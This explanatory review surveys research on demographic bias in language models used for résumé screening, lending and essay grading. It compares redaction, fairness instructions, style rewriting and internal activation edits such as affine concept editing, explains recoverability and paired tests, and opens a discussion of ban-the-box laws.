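In all three studies, removal took out every explicit sign of the attribute, and the cases contained few or no indirect ones. Equal treatment of the groups therefore followed logically, apart from noise. The experiments are more informative about side effects, such as refusals and lost accuracy, which could not have been predicted from logic alone. They do not show that the answer given without the attribute is the fair one.

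The results for instructions are more surprising because the design did not guarantee them. Most of the bias remained in the Japanese résumé test and in DeepSeek's triage decisions, even when the cue was obvious and the instruction to ignore it was explicit. The same fairness instruction reduced Gemini's bias against women but gave GPT-4.1-Nano a bias against men.

None of the three papers reports results for redacted cases that also carry the instruction. Those results would show how much the wording alone changes the answers. Some employers use both together, in products such as Lever's. If the wording makes a model more generous or less consistent, it would do so on every application those employers process, including those where redaction has removed everything the model was told to ignore.

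### Lending and grading

The newest studies of lending and grading each test only one of the strategies. *MASCA* (2025) describes a credit assessment system that combines several language models. On 115 applications, the system made 75 correct decisions when the applicants appeared as men, 67 when they appeared as women and 59 when the researchers removed gender. The researchers take the last figure as a sign of indirect bias from related information, but a fall in accuracy isn't evidence of bias. The system may have handled the missing field badly, and with so few applications some of the difference could be chance.

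*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) tested whether models that grade students' answers can ignore how the answers are written. This matters for discrimination because non-native phrasing can reveal a student's national origin. The researchers wrote 60 answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each one with grammar errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing. They told two models not to penalize grammar, style or informal language.

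| Change to the essay | Points lost out of 10, LLaMA 3.3 70B | Points lost out of 10, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, where an answer is more clearly right or wrong, the penalties were mostly close to zero. Every prompt contained the instruction, so the instruction may have reduced a larger penalty or had no effect. Some of the penalty may be deserved, since rewriting an essay in slang can weaken its argument.

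Software can hide a writing style, which can't be blacked out, by rewriting every text in the same style. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tried this on US consumers' complaints about financial companies. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, levels of education and social positions. GPT-4o-mini then put 18,000 of these versions into one plain, polite style before deciding what remedy the customer should get. This shrank the gap in remedies by 94% for education and 87% for social status, and the model still responded to the facts of a complaint about as strongly as before.

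Before standardization, no group was more than half a percentage point more likely than another to be offered money on the complaints that Priest set aside for the main test. In a second system, the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps between groups. The rewriting also did not make individual decisions more stable. Before standardization, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system.

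Rewriting can also change the facts. Two other language models compared samples of the rewritten complaints with the originals and flagged changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. A university that standardized essays this way would risk grading arguments the student never made. It would also have to exempt any assignment meant to test how well students write.

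## What redacted résumés and essays still reveal

In the experiments that tested removal and instruction on the same cases, deleting a name or pronoun left almost no clues to the person's identity. Real documents usually contain more clues. A résumé without a name may still mention Tamil, netball or volunteering at a mosque, and a student's phrasing may suggest that English is not her first language.

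Researchers measure what a redacted document gives away with a recoverability test:

1. They remove the name and other explicit identifiers.
2. They ask a language model to guess the person's gender or ethnicity, or they train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort documents into groups.
3. They compare the guesses with chance.
4. They remove one kind of cue at a time, such as hobbies, and see how much worse the guesses get.

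Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o 5,592 essays by US school students and asked whether each writer was a native speaker of English. Its accuracy averaged about 82% across six essay topics, but about 90% of the writers were native speakers, so answering "native" every time would have done better. GPT-4o beat that strategy on only one topic, where a quarter of the writers were non-native speakers (86% against 75%). It may still have recognized many non-native writers while mislabeling some native ones, but we can't tell from its overall accuracy.

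Many researchers therefore report an F1 score, which they calculate separately for each group:

- precision = correct guesses of the group / all guesses of the group
- recall = correct guesses of the group / all members of the group
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 25 of 100 applicants are Malay, and a model labels 30 applicants as Malay, 24 of them correctly. Its precision is 80% (24 of 30), its recall is 96% (24 of 25), and its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.87. The overall score is the average of all the groups' F1 scores. Perfect guessing scores 1, while random guessing scores about 0.25 with four equally large groups and about 0.5 with two.

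### Gender in real résumés

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, started with 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms. They paired men and women with similar experience, degrees and skills, so that a classifier couldn't predict gender just from the different jobs men and women tend to do. This left 348,000 résumés.

They measured recoverability by AUC, which is the chance that the classifier, given one résumé from a woman and one from a man, rates the woman's as more likely to have come from a woman. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

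| Removed from the résumés | Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Simple word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, emails and links | Simple word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Simple word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Simple word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | Language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing words | Language model | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing words | Language model | 0.54 |

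Removing names, the step most employers rely on, lowered the score only from 0.85 to 0.78. Switching to a better classifier then reversed much of the redaction's effect, with no change to the text. How much a redacted résumé reveals therefore depends on the reader as well as the document, and redaction that kept a résumé fairly anonymous against 2021 software may not do so against a current model.

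Some of the revealing words were obvious, such as "ballet" for women and "forklift" for men. Others were words no one would think to redact, such as "carefully," which the classifier associated with women, and "aggressively," which it associated with men.

The last two rows may overstate what deleting words achieves. Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the classifier after each round of deletions, and a retrained one might have found other cues.

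### Languages and hobbies in Singapore

To find out which cues matter, Tan and colleagues had a language model write one plain, nameless résumé for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore. They then made 40 more versions of each by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, with five versions for every combination of four ethnic groups and two genders. One version for a Chinese man listed Mandarin, a robotics club, repairing electronics for the community and building computers. One for a Malay woman listed Malay, traditional dance, teaching dance to children and performing at weddings. Including the plain résumés, there were 4,100.

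The researchers asked models to guess applicants' ethnicity and gender. The models' F1 scores were 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. These scores are close to an upper limit because the prompt told the models to guess from stereotypes, the researchers had chosen the cues to match stereotypes, and few real applicants fit a stereotype in all four categories. In a check, 32 volunteers in Singapore did about as well as the models once they had seen all the cues.

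The next table shows how Gemini 3 Flash did as the researchers took cues away.

| Cues left in the résumé | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |

The model could infer ethnicity from languages alone, but it inferred gender only from activities, volunteering and hobbies. Because the researchers always removed languages last, the test doesn't show whether the other cues would still reveal ethnicity without them.

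Tan and colleagues also had 18 models judge the résumés. In one test, each model scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and a résumé made the shortlist if it got or tied for the top score for its job. All 41 versions for a job had the same qualifications, so all should have tied. But on average, a group's résumés made the shortlist only about 30% of the time, and the gap between the groups shortlisted most and least often averaged 6.3 percentage points. Chinese men tended to rank highest and Malay women lowest. Asking the models to explain their scores raised the average gap to 7.2 points, although the gap narrowed in about as many models as it widened.

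The scores differed much less than the shortlists. Most groups' average scores were within about 2% of the model's overall average. But when a shortlist includes only applicants with the top score, anyone who scores even one point lower is rejected.

Some of these differences could reflect real qualifications, since a robotics club may suggest technical skill. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test that varied only the languages line, comparing each version with the plain résumé, which had no such line. The version with Chinese languages had the highest win rate in all four models they tested. The gap between the best and worst language groups ranged from 0.8 percentage points for a Mistral model to 13.3 for GPT-5-mini. No advertisement required a particular language, but about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin might reasonably count as useful anyway.

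### Résumés that list only English

An employer could respond to these results by deleting the languages line. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao tested whether that would be enough. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 620 versions, all listing English as the only language. The versions differed in a passage about community work, activities and interests, which used explicit, moderate or faint cues to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background.

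Nine fairly small open models then guessed the applicant's background or answered that they couldn't tell. They named the intended group 75.7% of the time. Every model was always right when the cues were explicit, but with faint cues, success ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% depending on the model. Some models can therefore often still infer an applicant's background after the languages line is deleted. An audit that used only obvious cues would miss these differences between models.

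Yet the cues had almost no effect on the scores. Any difference between minority and Anglo versions of a résumé that was shared across the models was below 0.13 points out of 100. Most models recommended shortlisting everybody, and in the others, the gaps between groups' shortlisting rates were well within the usual legal thresholds.

This result has two limits. A small shared effect could hide larger effects that point in opposite directions in different models. The applicants were also strong enough to meet every mandatory requirement, and a model that accepts everyone can't show a gap. Tan and colleagues gave their applicants deliberate weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so a hobby or a language could more easily affect the decision. The two studies also used different countries, models and cues, so they don't directly contradict each other.

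### When a test forbids ties

Chen and Xiao also had the models compare pairs of résumés, and the results depended heavily on whether ties were allowed. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of comparisons. When the researchers forbade ties, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. In forced choices against an Anglo version, minority applicants were selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants, as if they won 28 of every 100 comparisons and Anglo applicants won 72. The disparity disappeared when the models could declare ties.

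Suppose, for example, that a model compares 100 pairs of applicants and rates both applicants equally in 96 of them. In the other four, it rates the majority applicant higher three times and the minority applicant higher once.

| Rule | Majority applicant | Minority applicant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties allowed, each counting as half a win | 51 | 49 | 0.96 |
| Ties forbidden, and the model breaks every tie for the majority applicant | 99 | 1 | 0.01 |

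The model's assessment of the applicants is the same in both rows. The rows differ only in how the model decides cases where that assessment doesn't clearly favor one outcome.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious. That is fair if the employer treats tied applicants alike, for example by interviewing both or drawing lots. But an employer with 200 applicants and 20 interview places may well ask a model to choose between tied applicants. If the model consistently favors one group, applicants from the other lose interviews, even if the model's preference is weak. The forced-choice test may therefore accurately predict the results of this kind of screening, even though it overstates how differently the model rates the applicants.

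How far does this criticism apply to the Singapore study?

| Part of Tan and colleagues' design | Does the problem arise? |
|---|---|
| Comparing two résumés | Mostly not. The prompt allowed ties, and the researchers ran each comparison in both orders. |
| Using a plain résumé with no extra section as the opponent | Yes. Models may prefer a fuller résumé whatever it contains. |
| Scoring each résumé separately | No, though counting only top scores magnifies small differences. |
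| Removing languages last | This is a different problem. It leaves open what the other cues reveal alone. |

The missing section matters because Chen and Xiao found that, in forced choices, models preferred a résumé with a passage about the applicant's interests even when the passage contained no ethnic cue. A similar preference probably explains why résumés for every ethnic group in Singapore beat the plain résumé on average. In the languages-only test with GPT-5-mini, the version listing Chinese languages had an 89% win rate against an otherwise identical résumé without a languages line. But a preference for fuller résumés can't easily explain why Chinese versions did better than Malay or Indian ones, since those also had the extra section, and résumé length didn't predict success.

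Tan and colleagues' original scoring prompt told models to use the full range of scores, which might have encouraged them to invent differences. When the researchers replaced this with an instruction to give identical candidates identical scores, the average gap across four models fell only from 6.7 points to 6.1.

### Reading a cue and acting on it

A model may recognize an applicant's background without that affecting its decision. A cue may also affect the decision even if the model can't identify the group that the cue suggests. The table gives an invented example of each.

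| | Changing the cue changes the score | Changing the cue doesn't change the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Model can guess the group** | It guesses that an applicant who speaks Tamil is Indian, and scores her 5 points lower than if she spoke Mandarin. | It makes the same guess but gives the same score either way. |
| **Model can't guess the group** | It doesn't connect netball with women, but scores netball players 5 points below rugby players. | It doesn't connect netball with women and ignores sports. |

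A recoverability test shows an employer whether a model can guess the removed information. Only a paired test can show whether the remaining clues change the model's decisions and so whether applicants lose out. The netball case is the easiest to miss, because a model that can't guess the removed information looks safe even if it marks applicants down for mentioning netball. Such a model resembles a lender's or employer's model that has never seen anyone's race but still marks down a postcode.

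Most of Chen and Xiao's results fit the top right cell, but some of the models in Singapore seem to belong in the top left. A model's place in the table can also change with the prompt, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added details about a company and a limit on interviews.

A paired test needs a control, because almost any edit can move a score slightly. When Mohammadi and colleagues audited the Dutch CV sorter, swapping one name for another moved an applicant's score by about 0.6 points out of 100. Changing the phone number moved it by 0.5, so the effect of the name swap is weak evidence of bias. Masking the names of institutions moved the score by almost 1 point, and real, prestigious institutions might matter more than the invented ones in this test.

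### When AI writes the résumé

Some cues come from the software that wrote the document. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, paired each of 30 real but anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, half men's and half women's. Language models turned each pairing into a résumé in German. The researchers then deleted the names and contact details, replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, and trained a simple classifier to guess the gender of the original name from the remaining words.

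| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for German or Turkish name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Chance is 50% in both columns, so the résumés revealed gender but almost nothing about ethnicity. Because the men and women had identical profiles, the difference came from the models that wrote the résumés. They tended to describe women with the neutral word *Fachkraft* (specialist). For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used a gendered equivalent, such as *Fachmann*.

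The redaction changed *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* to a combined form, *Fach-mann/-frau*, but left *Fachkraft* as it was, so the combined form still pointed to a man. Changing all three to *Fachkraft* would have hidden this particular difference.

Leininger and colleagues did not test whether the wording affects hiring decisions, and they caution that leakage is not evidence of discrimination. They suggest that applicants who use AI to write a résumé leave their names out of the prompt.

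Employers who use AI to summarize applications face a similar problem. Nghiem and colleagues told models to use neutral language in nearly a million summaries. Of these, 99.6% left out the applicant's first name, and none contained a gendered pronoun. When the name changed, the factual sentences stayed largely the same, but the sentence evaluating the applicant sometimes shifted. Anyone reading such a summary would think it was anonymous. To keep the name from influencing the text, an employer has to remove it before the model writes the summary.

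### AI graders and a student's background

Telling a model about a student's background can change how it responds to the same work. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 graded one writing sample as if different eighth graders had written it. The grades varied with the student's race, social class and type of school. ChatGPT 3.5 is now an old model. Redaction would be easy here because a grader doesn't need any of these facts.

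An audit that compared only grades would also miss differences in feedback. In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), models wrote feedback on the same essays after being given a description of the student. Students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian or female received more praise and less constructive criticism. A student who is never told what is wrong with her essay may learn less. For Black, Hispanic and Asian students and those still learning English, the feedback also tended to assume weak English and over-explain its rules.

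Most essays carry no such label, but a model might still react to what it can infer about the writer. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade their essays from 1 to 6 in a separate session from the guessing test. The model rarely guessed the writer's gender, and its scores showed little gender bias. But when it had correctly identified the writer's language background, its scores differed from the human graders' by an average of 0.21 points more for non-native writers than for native writers. When it had guessed wrongly or not at all, the differences were slightly smaller for non-native writers.

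The essays that GPT-4o recognized as the work of non-native writers probably had the most unusual phrasing, which may make an essay harder to grade even for a reader who never thinks about where the writer comes from. The results therefore don't show that recognizing a non-native writer made the model grade her unfairly. The measure also counts scores that are too high, not just those that are too low. Yang and colleagues note that an earlier study of GPT-4 found no significant bias by gender or first language.

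Dialect raises the same problem. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and so shape what it learns to prefer. The reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English than to matching texts in mainstream English. A grader built on a model trained this way might have the same preference, although the study didn't test essay grading.

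Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, compared 2,019 tweets in African American English with equivalents in standard English. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. They tended to rate the African American English versions less favorably. The gap grew when the models were given both versions together, and grew further when the prompt named the dialects. A prompt meant to reduce the bias usually did so, but its effect varied with the wording and from run to run.

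Here the models could give both tweets the same rating, so a ban on ties did not cause the larger gap. A university that asks a model to rank essays may therefore get more dialect bias than one that has it grade each essay alone. But a result from tweets may not hold for essays, and a grading rubric might narrow the gap by giving the model something more relevant to judge.

### When style is part of the grade

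A student's style is harder to remove from an essay than a hobby is from a résumé, because style is often part of what the grader is supposed to assess, while a hobby can be deleted without changing the applicant's work history. A lower grade for non-native phrasing may be bias, a fair judgment of the writing, or some of each.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) shows how hard these are to separate. The researchers had a model score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The writers had 11 first languages, and human graders had sorted the essays into three proficiency bands. Even within a band, the model gave systematically higher scores to speakers of some languages than others.

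That could be bias, but it could also reflect real differences in ability, because each band covers a range of scores. Suppose the middle band runs from 40 to 60 points, and within it speakers of one language average 55 while speakers of another average 45. A fair grader would score the first group higher. According to the study, telling the two explanations apart would require either the original detailed scores or a second, independent set of ratings.

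Jadhav and colleagues avoided this problem by rewriting the same essay in different styles, which kept the argument roughly the same. One of their models took off 1.35 points out of 10 for non-native phrasing. If the rubric gives no points for language, the whole penalty is unfair. If language is worth 2 of the 10 points, the student has lost about two thirds of those points, which would be harsh for an essay that is easy to understand.

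A university could reduce this problem by grading argument and language separately. One copy of the model would grade the argument from a version rewritten in plain standard English, and another would grade the language from the original. Phrasing could then affect only the points the rubric assigns to it. The rewriting could still change the content, as it did in Priest's experiment.

### What further redaction costs

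Removing more cues also removes information that the decision-maker needs. Parasurama and Sedoc measured this by training a screening model to predict which applicants recruiters had called back. They could delete revealing words until the gender classifier's AUC fell to about 0.7 without making the screening model any worse. Deleting more words made the screening model's predictions worse, and the model was useless by the time gender was almost completely hidden.

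The trade-off may be less steep than this suggests. The researchers judged the screening model by how well it predicted recruiters' past decisions, so if the recruiters were biased, some of the lost accuracy was in copying their bias. Blacking out 40,000 different words also made the résumés unlike anything the model saw in training, and a model trained on heavily redacted résumés might do better. Still, some words carry information about both gender and qualifications, such as "sergeant," which suggests a man but also experience leading people.

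Uneven redaction also causes problems, as it did in the French trial of anonymous résumés. A program that deletes only hobbies with an ethnic association would leave minority applicants with thinner résumés than everyone else, and models seem to rate fuller ones higher. Deleting the whole hobbies section for every applicant avoids this, but then applicants get no credit for activities such as a robotics club.

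Employers can decide whether to remove each cue separately, by running a paired test on it and comparing any effect on the decision with the cue's relevance to the job. If a line about languages shifts the scores for an accounting job that needs only English, deleting it loses little useful information. For a nurse whose patients speak Tamil, the same line is a qualification, and the employer would do better to keep it and state in the advertisement that the job requires Tamil.

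## Removing race and gender inside the model

A third option is to leave the text alone and change the numbers the model computes from it, so that race and gender influence the answer less. Karvonen and Marks tried this on the résumés for which their instructions had failed.

A language model breaks text into short pieces, called tokens, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, has 18 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token. Each list marks a point in space, just as two numbers mark a point on a map.

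Suppose researchers run many prompts through a model twice, once with a typically Black name and once with a typically white one. If changing the name tends to shift the model's activations the same way, that shared shift is a direction for race. The position of a new résumé's activation along this direction indicates how strongly the model associates the text with one group or the other.

### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

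Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing. They estimated the directions from the short invented scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues, not from résumés, and repeated these steps for each layer:

1. Average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation (how much that number usually varies). Shrink or stretch the result to length 1. This is the direction, *u*.
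3. Find the position of each group's average along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a new résumé, move each activation *v* along *u* until its position is *b*.

In symbols:

- position of *v* = *v* · *u*
- edited *v* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) × *u*

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for both race and gender, at every token and every layer.

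In an invented example with two numbers per activation, group A averages (6, 8) and group B averages (2, 2), so the difference is (4, 6). If the standard deviations are 1 and 2, dividing the difference by them gives (4, 3). This has length 5, and dividing by that length gives *u* = (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at 9.6 and 2.8 along this direction, and the midpoint is 6.2.

| | Activation | Position along *u* | Edited activation | New position |
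|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant from group A | (5, 7) | 8.2 | (3.4, 5.8) | 6.2 |
| Applicant from group B | (3, 3) | 4.2 | (4.6, 4.2) | 6.2 |
| Average of group A | (6, 8) | 9.6 | (3.28, 5.96) | 6.2 |
| Average of group B | (2, 2) | 2.8 | (4.72, 4.04) | 6.2 |

The applicant from group A is 2 units past the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 2 × (0.8, 0.6), or (1.6, 1.2). Afterwards all the applicants have the same position along *u*. They still differ in other ways, as they should, because the rest of the activation carries information such as their skills.

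A cruder edit sets the position to zero. Karvonen and Marks found that the Gemma 3 models could not give valid answers after this edit. In the example, zero is well outside the range between the two groups, so later layers would receive numbers unlike their usual inputs.

### Résumés that name a college

The edit worked well on all four open models that Karvonen and Marks tested. Racial gaps had averaged up to 11 percentage points when the prompt included details about a company. With the edit, gaps were usually under 1 point and always below 2.5. These figures are averages over the four instructions, so the gap under any one wording may have been larger. Every prompt also contained an instruction, so the experiment shows only what the edit adds to an instruction.

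Karvonen and Marks also tested a residual cue, college affiliation. They removed the personal details from the résumés and added one line saying the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. They paired colleges of broadly similar academic standing in the same city, Howard with Georgetown in Washington and Morehouse with Emory in Atlanta.

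Models favored the applicants from Howard and Morehouse. Across this test and a separate one for a highly selective job at General Motors, the largest gap was 7.6 points. The edit typically brought the gaps below 2.5 points, although the researchers had estimated its directions from scenarios unrelated to colleges.

The success of the edit aimed at race suggests that the models were responding largely to race. A college can also signal prestige or a field of study, and Morehouse is a men's college, but the edit should have made little difference if the models had been reacting only to prestige.

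This is the edit's main advantage over redaction, which leaves many cues in real résumés. The edit needs no list of cues, and the model can still read where someone studied.

### Lost knowledge and changed acceptance rates

To check whether the edit damaged the models, Karvonen and Marks gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects. They also compared the share of candidates each model accepted before and after the edit.

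| Model | Change in MMLU score (points) | Accepted, plain prompt | Accepted, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.48 | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.11 | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −3.71 | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points with the plain prompt, which showed little bias to begin with. With the realistic prompt they changed by up to 13.5 points, which Karvonen and Marks attribute mainly to correcting bias.

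That explanation probably isn't enough for Gemma 3 12B. Its racial gap with Meta's details averaged about 10 points, so raising white candidates to the Black candidates' rate would add only about 5 points to the overall rate. Closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add about 5 more. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient toward everyone. An employer with 20 interview places could handle this by ranking the candidates, but a lender that approves everyone above a fixed standard would make more loans.

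A shift of this kind can show up in acceptance rates but not in the gap between groups. However, Karvonen and Marks compared acceptance rates with those of the unedited model, which was itself biased, rather than with a blinded baseline.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Affine concept editing belongs to a family of methods called concept erasure. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues described an influential early one in *Null It Out* (2020). They train a linear classifier, which predicts the attribute from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. They then remove the direction the classifier relies on, train another classifier on what is left, and repeat. One round of this isn't enough, because several directions can each reveal part of the attribute. But *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single removal, along the difference between the groups'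 averages, hid gender about as well as 35 rounds and disturbed other information less.

Nora Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that no linear classifier can predict an attribute better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activation. This is partly because a linear classifier's average score for a group is the score it would give to the group's average activation, so groups with the same average activation get the same average score. They also derived the smallest edit that makes the average activations equal.

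The guarantee has several gaps:

- **Nonlinear readers.** Suppose that a number inside the model is always 5 for group B, but is 4 for half of group A and 6 for the other half. Both groups average 5, yet anyone who checks whether the number is exactly 5 can separate them perfectly. Language models can make nonlinear checks of this kind.
- **New data.** The averages are equal on the cases used to calculate the edit, but may differ slightly on others.
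- **People with the same qualifications.** Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B have a degree, and a number inside the model is 5 for anyone with a degree, minus 3 for anyone in group A. Both groups average 1. But among people with degrees, group A is at 2 and group B at 5.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that after erasure with LEACE on chest X-rays, a classifier could still detect, among patients with the same diagnosis, which ones had a chest tube. The paper also proved that when the attribute being erased is related to the task, no edit can hide it from linear classifiers both overall and among people with the same task label without destroying all the linear information about the task.

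An employer that estimated a race direction from its own applicants could have this problem, because qualifications often differ between groups. Karvonen and Marks's directions should be less affected, since they came from scenarios that presented every group in similar circumstances.

Karvonen and Marks's edit lacks even the linear guarantee because they rescaled the direction, so the case for their method rests on its results rather than a proof. In the two-number example, the edited averages are (3.28, 5.96) and (4.72, 4.04), so a linear classifier could still separate the groups by the second number. Using the plain difference, (4, 6), would have moved both averages to (4, 5). They rescaled because it reduced the loss of knowledge in the Gemma 3 models.

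### Edits that did not carry over

Other researchers have had less success. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, that made admissions and hiring decisions about invented applicants. They searched for a "race subspace", a set of directions rather than a single one. Swapping this subspace between two applicants would have the same effect as swapping their names. For Gemma, the best subspace had 500 dimensions.

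Nguyen and Tan measured bias by how much the decision on one profile varied across Asian, Black, Latino and white names, on a scale from 0 to 50. Replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races cut Gemma's score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. Telling Gemma not to discriminate had raised the hiring score to 20.3. But when they deleted the subspace in the hiring task instead of averaging it, Gemma rejected everyone.

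The subspace from the admissions task also cut bias in hiring by 63%, but it failed when the researchers presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from about 41% to about 4%, which left few decisions that could differ by race. Results for LLaMA were even weaker.

This conflicts with Karvonen and Marks's finding that directions from short scenarios worked on long résumés. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited every token and layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited one token at one layer. Either difference could explain why the directions transferred better, but neither study tested the two separately. Edits, like instructions, need to be tested again whenever the prompt changes.

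In one medical study, a plain instruction worked better than an internal edit. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of simpler features that researchers can try to interpret. In two Gemma 2 models, they found a feature that responded to mentions of Black patients but also to cocaine use and incarceration.

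When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients who abused cocaine, 88% of the patients were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and switching off the feature lowered it to 46%. They then gave the models more realistic tasks, such as judging from hospital notes whether a patient was at risk of a condition. Switching off all the race features they had found barely changed the answers. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the racial gap in four of five tests, but over-corrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases the model's information about race may be spread out and mixed with medical concepts, so removing it would also remove knowledge the model needs.

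Bias can also reach a decision through another concept. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that an internal direction for expertise influenced hiring decisions, and that applicants' positions along it differed by race and gender. If an applicant's name has already lowered the model's estimate of her expertise, removing race afterwards won't correct that estimate. Editing every layer should reduce this risk, because it removes much of the race signal before the model can use it.

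### A signal that a fair model still carries

A model can pass a paired test and still carry information about race that could affect its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The model approved 27.3% of those with white names and 27.1% of those with Black names. But inside the model, the difference between the two versions grew through most of the layers, then nearly vanished in the last one.

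The researchers then multiplied the average difference by up to 40 and added it to 32 approved applications with white names. In some middle layers, this turned almost all the approvals into rejections. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect. A change this large wouldn't occur in normal use, but changing the prompt also brought out a bias. When the prompt told the model to favor applicants with "social credibility", judged partly by name and region, it approved 37.6% of white applicants and 10.0% of Black applicants.

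This strengthens the case for an internal edit, even in a model that looks fair, since an employer can't test every prompt in advance. But Tripathy and Buckmann added the race signal instead of removing it, so they didn't show that an edit would have protected the applicants.

### Who can use an internal edit

To edit activations, an employer needs access to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and has to run the model on machines the employer controls or rents. This is possible with open models such as Gemma and Mistral. A customer who sends prompts to Claude, GPT or Gemini can't edit activations, although the companies that run those models could offer the edit as a service.

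The edit also covers only attributes that researchers have found a direction for. Karvonen and Marks tested Black against white and male against female, and a single direction may not describe several ethnic groups. The edit would leave other influences in place, such as religion, which Arcuschin and colleagues found affected loan decisions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that models favored Black and female candidates but penalized disabled ones, so editing only race and gender could remove the advantages and leave the penalty.

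Dialect, which matters for grading, may be a more promising target. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a related edit reduced six models' preference for standard English more than extra training did. But when a text began in African American English, the edited models chose a continuation in the same dialect only 50 to 66% of the time.

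## What happened when laws and institutions withheld information

A law that hides information can cover thousands of employers for years, which gives them time to look for other clues to the hidden fact. Experiments on recruiters and models rarely last long enough to show this. But governments don't choose at random where to pass such laws, so it is harder than in an experiment to tell which later changes the law caused.

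### Criminal records

"Ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask about criminal convictions on job application forms, where applicants often answer by ticking a box. Employers can usually still check later, for example after the first interview in New Jersey or after a conditional job offer in New York City (Agan and Starr, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, 2016). By 2021, 37 states and 150 cities and counties had some version of the policy (Kaestner and Wang, *Ban-the-Box Laws*, 2024).

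Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men in particular, because they are more likely than other applicants to have a conviction. But the form still shows the applicant's name, which can suggest their race. An employer who wants to avoid people with convictions can then use race to guess who has one, which is called statistical discrimination.

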